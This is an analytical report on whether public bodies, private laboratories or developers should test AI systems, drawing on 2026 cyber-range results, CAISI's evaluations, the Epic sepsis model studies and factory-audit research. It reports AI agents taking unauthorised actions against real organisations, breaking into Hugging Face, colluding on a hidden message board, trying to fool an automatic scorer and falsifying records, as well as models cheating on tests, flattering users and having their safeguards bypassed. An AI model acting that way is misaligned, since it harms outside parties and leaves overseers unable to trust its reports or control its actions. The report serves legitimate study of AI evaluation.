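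Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) adds that only a government agency has the authority to get everyone concerned to agree on what to measure. It cites NIST's work on face recognition as a precedent. Since 2017 developers have voluntarily submitted their algorithms to NIST, which ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds. Buyers can then compare products without testing each one. Frontier models are harder to rank because experts may disagree about how dangerous an answer about chemistry is, whereas a face recognition match is either right or wrong.

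### A British test of hacking ability

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest test of whether models can break into computer networks. The test used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

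The new range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no weak path for models to find. Each model received a goal and administrative control of the research department's computers, but no advice on how to reach the goal.

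The table combines figures from Constantin and from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

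Several conditions favoured the models. Their cyber safeguards were off. The network had automatic protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders or trying to stop them. Some Windows security features were off too, and the software lacked recent updates. AISI's mistake in setting up the range also let the models reach internal systems sooner than intended, though still without login credentials. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test models from both outside and inside the network.

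AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*). This is a reasonable description of the models' skill, because a larger budget or a human guide might have improved their performance. But it would be wrong to treat the results as a minimum estimate of the danger to a well-run company, since its security staff might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack.

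Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds against this network. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do against others.

The NCSC turned the result into official advice. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He told organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and to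 fix vulnerabilities within hours. A private laboratory could have published the same figures, but not with instructions from the national authority.

The cost of testing is another reason for public funding. At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000, which any laboratory could afford. The main expense was the range, which took five months of specialist work. A model solved it the first time AISI used it, so AISI will soon need a harder one. A private laboratory would have to recover the cost of this work from the few companies that make frontier models.

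Private firms can also test for such abilities. One helped to build Zero Energy, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the private laboratory's own tests of one of the models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges in Irregular's main test, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group, which Irregular calls "Elite", so the test could still measure a better model.

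### CAISSI's evaluations

CAISI has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024. By May 2026, when it added three more developers, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre versions with weakened safeguards or none, which show what someone could do with a model after stealing it or getting around its filters. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Few private laboratories could offer a developer all of this.

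The centre used to publish some of its findings. In November 2024 it reported that its researchers had used publicly available techniques to get past the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The finding gave anyone building a product on the model a reason not to rely on those safeguards alone.

In June 2026 White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to remove its announcement of the May agreements. The centre continued to test models internally. One joint assessment did appear on the British institute's website in July. It found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models in cyber ability.

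Secrecy is justified for details that would help an attacker, but it is harder to justify for a short statement that a model's safeguards had failed, because that statement would be useful to every company planning to build on the model.

### Who directs a public tester

The centre has also lost its leaders. In April 2026 the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his arrival. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which oversees the centre.

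In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which carries the story, reports that critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others expect that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

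None of these accounts describes an altered finding. But since the centre no longer publishes its assessments, outsiders could not easily discover one.

Although a public tester has no client, its superiors may care how a test turns out. The American government wants American companies to stay ahead of China's, and CAISI is also those companies' main point of contact in government for testing and research. An official who reports that a leading American model is unsafe may therefore disappoint the people who decide CAISI's budget, whereas a private laboratory that disappoints a client can look for another.

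### Britain's access to American models

Britain's AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI, which receives $10 million a year, and in October 2026 Britain announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But Britain has no major AI developer of its own, and AISI depends on voluntary agreements with companies that are mostly American. In September 2026 it learned that the US government could easily interrupt its access.

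Early that month AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic said it was making the model available only to certain American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

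In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express, he told reporters that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By 10 November AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

The interruption lasted only weeks, but a model is released within weeks of its completion, and a tester without access during that time can't warn anyone before the release. A private laboratory in London would not have had access either, since Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to nobody outside the United States. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then keep its best model out of the country.

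### New York's centre

In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, the first state-run AI testing programme in the United States. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers belonging to Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private organisations. They will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

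The centre can study only what companies make public, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. A state law, the RAISE Act, will help a little. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But it won't give the centre access to unreleased models.

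The New York centre is publicly funded and has no client, but it has no better access to models than a private laboratory with an ordinary account. It could do its most thorough work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. This work would be useful, because AISI found in July 2026 that recent open models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

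### A public tester's own accident

Dangerous tests can also go wrong when a government runs them. On 28 July 2026 AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had given AI agents access to the open internet, with some safety filters off, to see how they might carry out cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Of the 19 such actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

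AISI disclosed the incident and paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, before resuming most testing around the end of September. The Zero Energy runs took place with the internet off. AISI responded well, but it decided for itself, with help from the NCSC, when it was ready to start again. A private laboratory in the same position would probably have to satisfy its clients, and perhaps an accreditation body, before it resumed testing.

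### Dividing the work

Many people would have public bodies run national-security tests and develop testing methods, and leave the much larger number of ordinary tests to private laboratories. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, which is fast enough to cover a handful of developers but not the applications built on their models.

AISI already does much of the work on methods. It has offered Inspect, its software for testing language models, for free since 2024. It has since released a tool that helps testers follow what an agent did and another that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough. A new laboratory can use all of them without paying a programmer to write its own. AISI's research also helps others avoid misleading results. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it showed that limiting an agent's computing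 power changes how capable the agent appears.

The division is less clear for national security, where Irregular, SecureBio and Scale AI already work. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that government evaluators have an "unclear mission" if the largest companies are also encouraged to use internal and external evaluators. A sensible division would reserve the tests that need classified knowledge for public bodies and leave the rest to private specialists.

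Private laboratories would also need to know what the public testers found. Suppose CAISSI discovers that a model's safeguards often fail in long conversations, and a laboratory is about to test a hospital's chatbot built on that model. The laboratory could test long conversations first if it knew of the weakness, but otherwise it may use its 50 hours on short ones and report no problems. CAISSI could brief approved laboratories in confidence, but they might then be unable to explain their results to their clients.

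### Can a tester judge other testers?

A public body that tests AI seems well qualified to decide which private laboratories are competent, but it would sometimes be judging laboratories that had contradicted its findings. Suppose a public institute reports that a model resists attack, and a small laboratory then breaks the model's safeguards in an afternoon. If the institute is due to decide on the laboratory's licence next year, the laboratory may hesitate to publish its result. The institute might also prefer applicants who use its own software and methods, even if others work better.

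Helping private testers creates fewer problems if the help is open to all, as Inspect is. By contrast, SpecterOps now has experience with Zero Energy that its rivals lack, and Scale AI is in a similar position with DualChem.

Britain has largely separated these jobs. AISI tests frontier models, the National Physical Laboratory develops measurement methods, and UKAS accredits laboratories. In the United States, NIST houses CAISSI, runs an open testbed and accredits laboratories. The June draft of the federal law would have combined these jobs further by letting CAISSI's director license private verifiers. The July bill gives that power to a new Under Secretary instead, which is an improvement as long as the same official does not also run the government's tests.

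Public testers could also undergo the checks they expect of others, including proficiency testing. Public institutes from several countries held a joint agent-testing exercise in 2025. If private laboratories took part in the next one and the organisers published everyone's results, customers could see whether the public testers deserved to set the standard.

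## Whether outside laboratories find what developers miss

Supporters of private, licensed and public testing all assume that outsiders find faults a developer's own team overlooks. Checking this requires published results from both the developer and an outside tester on the same system, and these are rare. Singapore's pilot kept its results confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' system cards often leave out how outside testers worked and sometimes don't name them. METR's estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's research comes close to allowing this comparison, but it was for a different model from the one in the system card.

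### A sepsis warning in another hospital

The clearest case is a program for predicting sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released the program in 2018. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and checked it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

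*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction program on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The researchers measured the program's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

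Hospital staff also need to know how many alerts will be false, which the AUC doesn't show. At the threshold the researchers chose, which was within Epic's recommended range, the program raised an alert in 18% of 38,455 hospital stays, or about 6,900. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, reports that the program missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It caught the other 843, so about 12% of the alerts were correct.

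Epic had more data than Michigan, but it defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, who led the work, on two problems with this definition. Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital bills, which record the condition inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the program learned to predict which cases clinicians would notice and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

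Epic replied that the threshold was too low for ordinary ward staff and that hospitals need to tune the program before using it. It said the program would probably have identified 183 patients, or 7% of the sepsis cases, whom staff might otherwise have missed. It also said that customers could see the full formula, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A low threshold can explain false alarms, but it can't explain the low AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account.

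In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm that hospitals can tune on their own past records, and it adopted an international definition of sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic began this work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study can't have prompted it.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. The model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside test largely confirmed the developer's result. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare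 in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

These studies don't prove that the outside figure is always right. The old version's AUC in the four health systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so in at least one of them it did as well as Epic had promised. The new version's AUC also depended on the measure, falling to between 0.72 and 0.83 when the researchers judged every score produced during a hospital stay instead of one result per patient. On Epic's advice, they also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, which removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases.

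Michigan's hospitals were also Epic's customers, so their testing was second-party. They had the patient records that a private laboratory would have had to get from someone else.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. Both used the public APIs open to any software developer, and each relaxed some of its safety filters for the other's tests.

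*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. One Claude model played the users and invented difficult situations for four OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's own, and another scored the conversations. The OpenAI model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than the researchers expected. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 proposed a very risky portfolio for a 68-year-old widow who had said she was worried about volatility, and calculated how much her adviser's fees would rise. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning they flattered users or agreed with them too easily.

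OpenAI (2025) found weaknesses in the Claude models as well. In tests of how often models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made things up more often. Prompts designed to bypass safeguards generally worked more often on the Claude models than on o3 and o4-mini, although in one test the Claude models did as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

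It is less clear whether either company learned of a fault it had missed. OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. It valued the less familiar scenarios, such as whether a model would report its operator's wrongdoing to the press, mainly as a check on how its models behave outside the areas it usually tests. OpenAI has an obvious reason to say it already knew about its faults, but neither report contradicts it. The exercise therefore gives some evidence that outsiders can confirm a developer's findings and test a wider range of situations, but less evidence that they discover serious problems.

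The results also don't support a ranking of the two companies. OpenAI had built one set of conversations by attacking its own models, so the Claude models had an advantage on that set. Anthropic couldn't read the OpenAI models' private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its testing software didn't work well with that model. Both testers had the staff and tools of a frontier developer, so a small laboratory with the same access might have found less.

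### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. No outside laboratory was in a position to catch the break-in either.

OpenAI then invited METR, which took no payment, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators did in six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

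OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, were using an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that a fault in the benchmark made impossible. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers, as early reports had said. It also found that more than 7% of the records contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though only in small experiments that were easy to notice.

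OpenAI's own report was consistent with this. It found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the two reports were not independent, because METR worked with data that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that METR's work informed its analysis. Readers can't tell which findings OpenAI would have made without METR's help.

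METR could not test the model behind most of the attack, an internal prototype that OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events up to 13 July. This excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and how the behaviour had developed during training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that the cuts it does not point out did not matter to its conclusions.

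The records were too long for three people to read, so METR had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. These agents made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably. METR says it can't rule out that the agents misled it. A reader of the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected in a comment that this method would fail completely if the models really were working together against their overseers. METR checked what it could by hand but considered a fully manual investigation impossible in the time available.

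### Why access changes the result

METR's investigation also shows how much a finding can depend on access. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, for which it selected about 285 records by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited the investigators back twice and added 1,196 records (some duplicates) of agents that had used the message board. METR revised its report substantially each time. It first thought a name on the message board referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that the name belonged to an agent that had organised much of the cheating.

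An outside tester may have one or more of four kinds of access:

- The public interface allows the tester to send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would.
- A version without safeguards, like those that CAISSI often receives, can lead to a different result. One tester may find that a product refuses dangerous requests while another finds that the model can answer them, and both can be right.
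- Access to internals covers the model's private reasoning, its parameters and the computations inside it. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, METR used the model's reasoning to check whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that this was unlikely, but the reasoning also revealed many cases of cheating.
- Company records, such as incident logs and notes of decisions, can show whether staff followed their own rules.

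Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, summarised in the table, so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it. Miles Brundage used to head policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
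| 2. Moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, incident records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computer hardware, premises inspected without warning | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

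Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and say the leading companies should soon reach the second. In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth not yet feasible. Their cost estimates are very uncertain. Their claims about what each level can find are reasoned predictions, because nobody has tested the levels against each other.

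They also warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from a thorough check of one system. A developer has many models at once, and the one it shows to testers may be the best behaved. The Hugging Face break-in supports this warning, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that led the attack. A laboratory that tested only the company's next product would not have examined that prototype.

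### Time, computing power and the stage of testing

Outside testers also have less time than they need. In July 2026, some told Axios that they were getting days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. A laboratory limited to 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous action that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

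During METR's work at OpenAI, the company let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens (pieces of words) a minute, ten times the original limit. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credit in six days, as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire first-level audit to cost. Few laboratories could investigate an incident of this size unless the developer supplied the computing power.

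Good test questions can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them might cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it would put the people whose systems it searched at risk.

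More time and money won't solve every problem in testing. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and detect when they are being tested, a problem for in-house teams too.

The last difference is timing. Outsiders usually test a model shortly before its release, but a model can do harm earlier, as OpenAI's prototype did. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore wants outside testing during training. OpenAI had this earlier access, which gave it a chance to prevent the attack, but it did not do so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that its staff had indications of trouble and that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

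### In-house and third-party testing compared

| Point | In-house team | Outside laboratory | Usual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can examine internals, logs and unreleased versions | Often has only the public interface, and depends on the developer for more | In-house |
| Time | Can work on a model for months | Often has days or weeks | In-house |
| Computing power | Uses the company's own machines | Faces usage limits and high costs | In-house |
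| Stage | Can test from early training onwards | Usually tests a nearly finished model | In-house |
| Definitions and scenarios | May repeat assumptions made during development | Can define a fault differently and try unfamiliar situations | Outside |
| Conditions of use | May lack data from the place where customers use the system | Can test there if a customer supplies the data | Outside, for applications |

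The developer has the advantage on the first four points. This supports the view of the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them, even though the Forum is an industry body of frontier developers and would be expected to say this. In the best-documented miss, however, Epic had access, time and computing power, and still reported a figure that didn't hold up in Michigan because it had chosen a poor definition. Another year of in-house testing with the same definition would probably have produced the same figure.

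There is good evidence that outside tests can find important faults that developers have missed in applications such as hospital software. There is much less evidence for frontier models. Outsiders have confirmed, explained and added to what developers knew about these models, but these cases don't show how often outsiders find serious faults that developers would have overlooked.

A controlled comparison could settle whether outside laboratories find what developers miss. Several developers would each provide a few unreleased models, and a neutral body would plant known faults in some of them, such as a tendency to leak data in long conversations. The developer's team and several outside laboratories would test the same models for the same number of weeks. The organisers would randomly give some laboratories only the public interface and others access to internals and records as well. Everyone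 would submit sealed results before seeing anyone else's, unlike in both of the frontier cases above, where the developer saw the outsiders' findings before it published its own. Experts would then judge how serious each fault was without knowing who had found it.

The overlap between the two lists would also help estimate how many faults both sides had missed. Suppose the developer finds 40 faults and a laboratory finds 30, of which 20 are on both lists. The laboratory found half of the developer's faults. If its 30 faults are also half of the total, there are about 60. The two lists contain 50 different faults, so about 10 remain undiscovered. This assumes the two sides search independently. If both tend to overlook the same subtle faults, the true number is higher, so the study would need planted faults as a check. The organisers should also follow the models for a year after release and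 record any harmful faults that nobody had found.

Having three laboratories test ten models would cost $9 million to $18 million at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate for the first level. Giving some of the laboratories deeper access would cost more, but the total would still be a small part of the $1 billion that Anthropic alone plans to invest in embedded evaluation and similar work.

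## Whether a laboratory can be independent of the company that pays it

A laboratory has to report any serious fault it finds, but the company that will look bad is often the one paying the laboratory.

### Why leniency can pay

The developer usually chooses the tester, pays it, decides what it may examine, and decides whether to hire it again. A developer that dislikes a harsh report can switch to another laboratory the next year without having to complain.

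Suppose a laboratory earns a profit of $100,000 a year from one developer, which normally has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each year. A renewal is then worth about $1 million on average, counting the later renewals it makes possible ($100,000 divided by the 10% yearly chance of losing the contract). If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 60%, it costs the laboratory an average of $300,000 (30% of $1 million). A lenient report is also risky, because somebody may expose it. If exposure would cost the laboratory $2 million in profit from other clients, the lenient report is more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 15%.

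These figures are invented, but they help in judging the remedies. A remedy can reduce what a laboratory loses by being honest, or make a lenient report more likely to be exposed.

A laboratory can be lenient without lying, by running fewer prompts, accepting a narrower question or describing a failure as an area for improvement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's two new auditing laws, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

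The need to protect its reputation can keep a laboratory honest when readers soon learn whether its reports were right, because a report is worth buying only if readers believe it. A hospital, for example, will probably notice if the software it paid to have tested keeps misreading scans. But a dangerous ability in a frontier model might stay hidden for years, and a laboratory that failed to report it would keep its reputation in the meantime.

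### The comparison with credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the financial crisis of 2008, bond sellers paid for the grades and could shop around for a good one. Many highly rated mortgage bonds then failed. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat this mistake.

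*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of credit-rating agencies. The first found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the team at the same agency that dealt with the business side, and that the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The second compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

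AI testing has the same basic weakness, because the seller picks the examiner and most readers can't check the work. Frontier testing also has very few large clients, so losing one hurts a laboratory's income.

In other ways AI testers are in a weaker position than the credit rating agencies were. Many financial rules relied on credit ratings, so sellers of bonds needed one, while most developers can still release a model without an outside test. An agency could also form a view of many borrowers from their published accounts. A laboratory can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, so it depends on the developer even if it takes no fee. Bonds also eventually pay out or default, which gave researchers thousands of cases to check for bias, whereas AI testers have no comparable record.

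The comparison is also unfair to some testers. The agencies were for-profit companies, while several of the best-known frontier evaluators are nonprofits, and at least one takes no money from developers.

### An experiment with factory auditors

The best experiment on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories have needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory in the study chose and paid a private firm, which visited in three different seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

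The system had strict rules on paper. The regulator certified audit teams and reviewed them every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

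The researchers worked with the regulator on a trial that covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random for a new system, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
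4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the trial, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% of them exceeded it. In the table, which compares the two systems, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

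| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just under the limit. Better auditors do not explain the change, because 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the second year, and comparing each firm's reports under the two systems gave a similar result.

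The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, and the auditors' fee also nearly doubled, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. Without back-checks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If factories still chose their own auditors, auditors would gain from being known as lenient even with back-checks.

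### What may not carry over to AI

The Gujarat system would fit ordinary AI applications fairly well, because there are many of them and several laboratories could test each one. Suppose a scheme assigns laboratories to customer-service chatbots and has a second laboratory repeat a random 20% of the tests with new questions. If a laboratory softens five reports in a year, there is about a 67% chance that the second laboratory will repeat at least one of those tests (1 − 0.8⁵). For a frontier tester that writes only two reports a year and softens both, the chance would be 36%, but with so few reports the scheme could repeat every test.

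Repeated tests are harder to interpret for AI models than for chimney emissions, where two engineers sampling the same chimney should get similar readings. Two laboratories that attack the same model may honestly find different faults, especially if one is more inventive. A scheme that paid testers for agreeing with each other could therefore penalise the better one.

Gujarat's regulator also had power over the factories. In the year before the trial, it cut off electricity or water to about 10% of those in the study. An accurate report on an AI model usually has no such consequence. If the developer can ignore the report, an honest auditor may do little to make the model safer.

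### Who funds the testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers payment to all its outside assessors, as money or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in without payment, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It can't take donations from employees of frontier developers either. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

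This approach has recently attracted a lot of money. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. In all of 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to CNBC (2026).

METR still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models, and it uses large amounts of free computing. It has disclosed that both give it a reason to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports. It also has to compete with those companies for staff, according to *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*.

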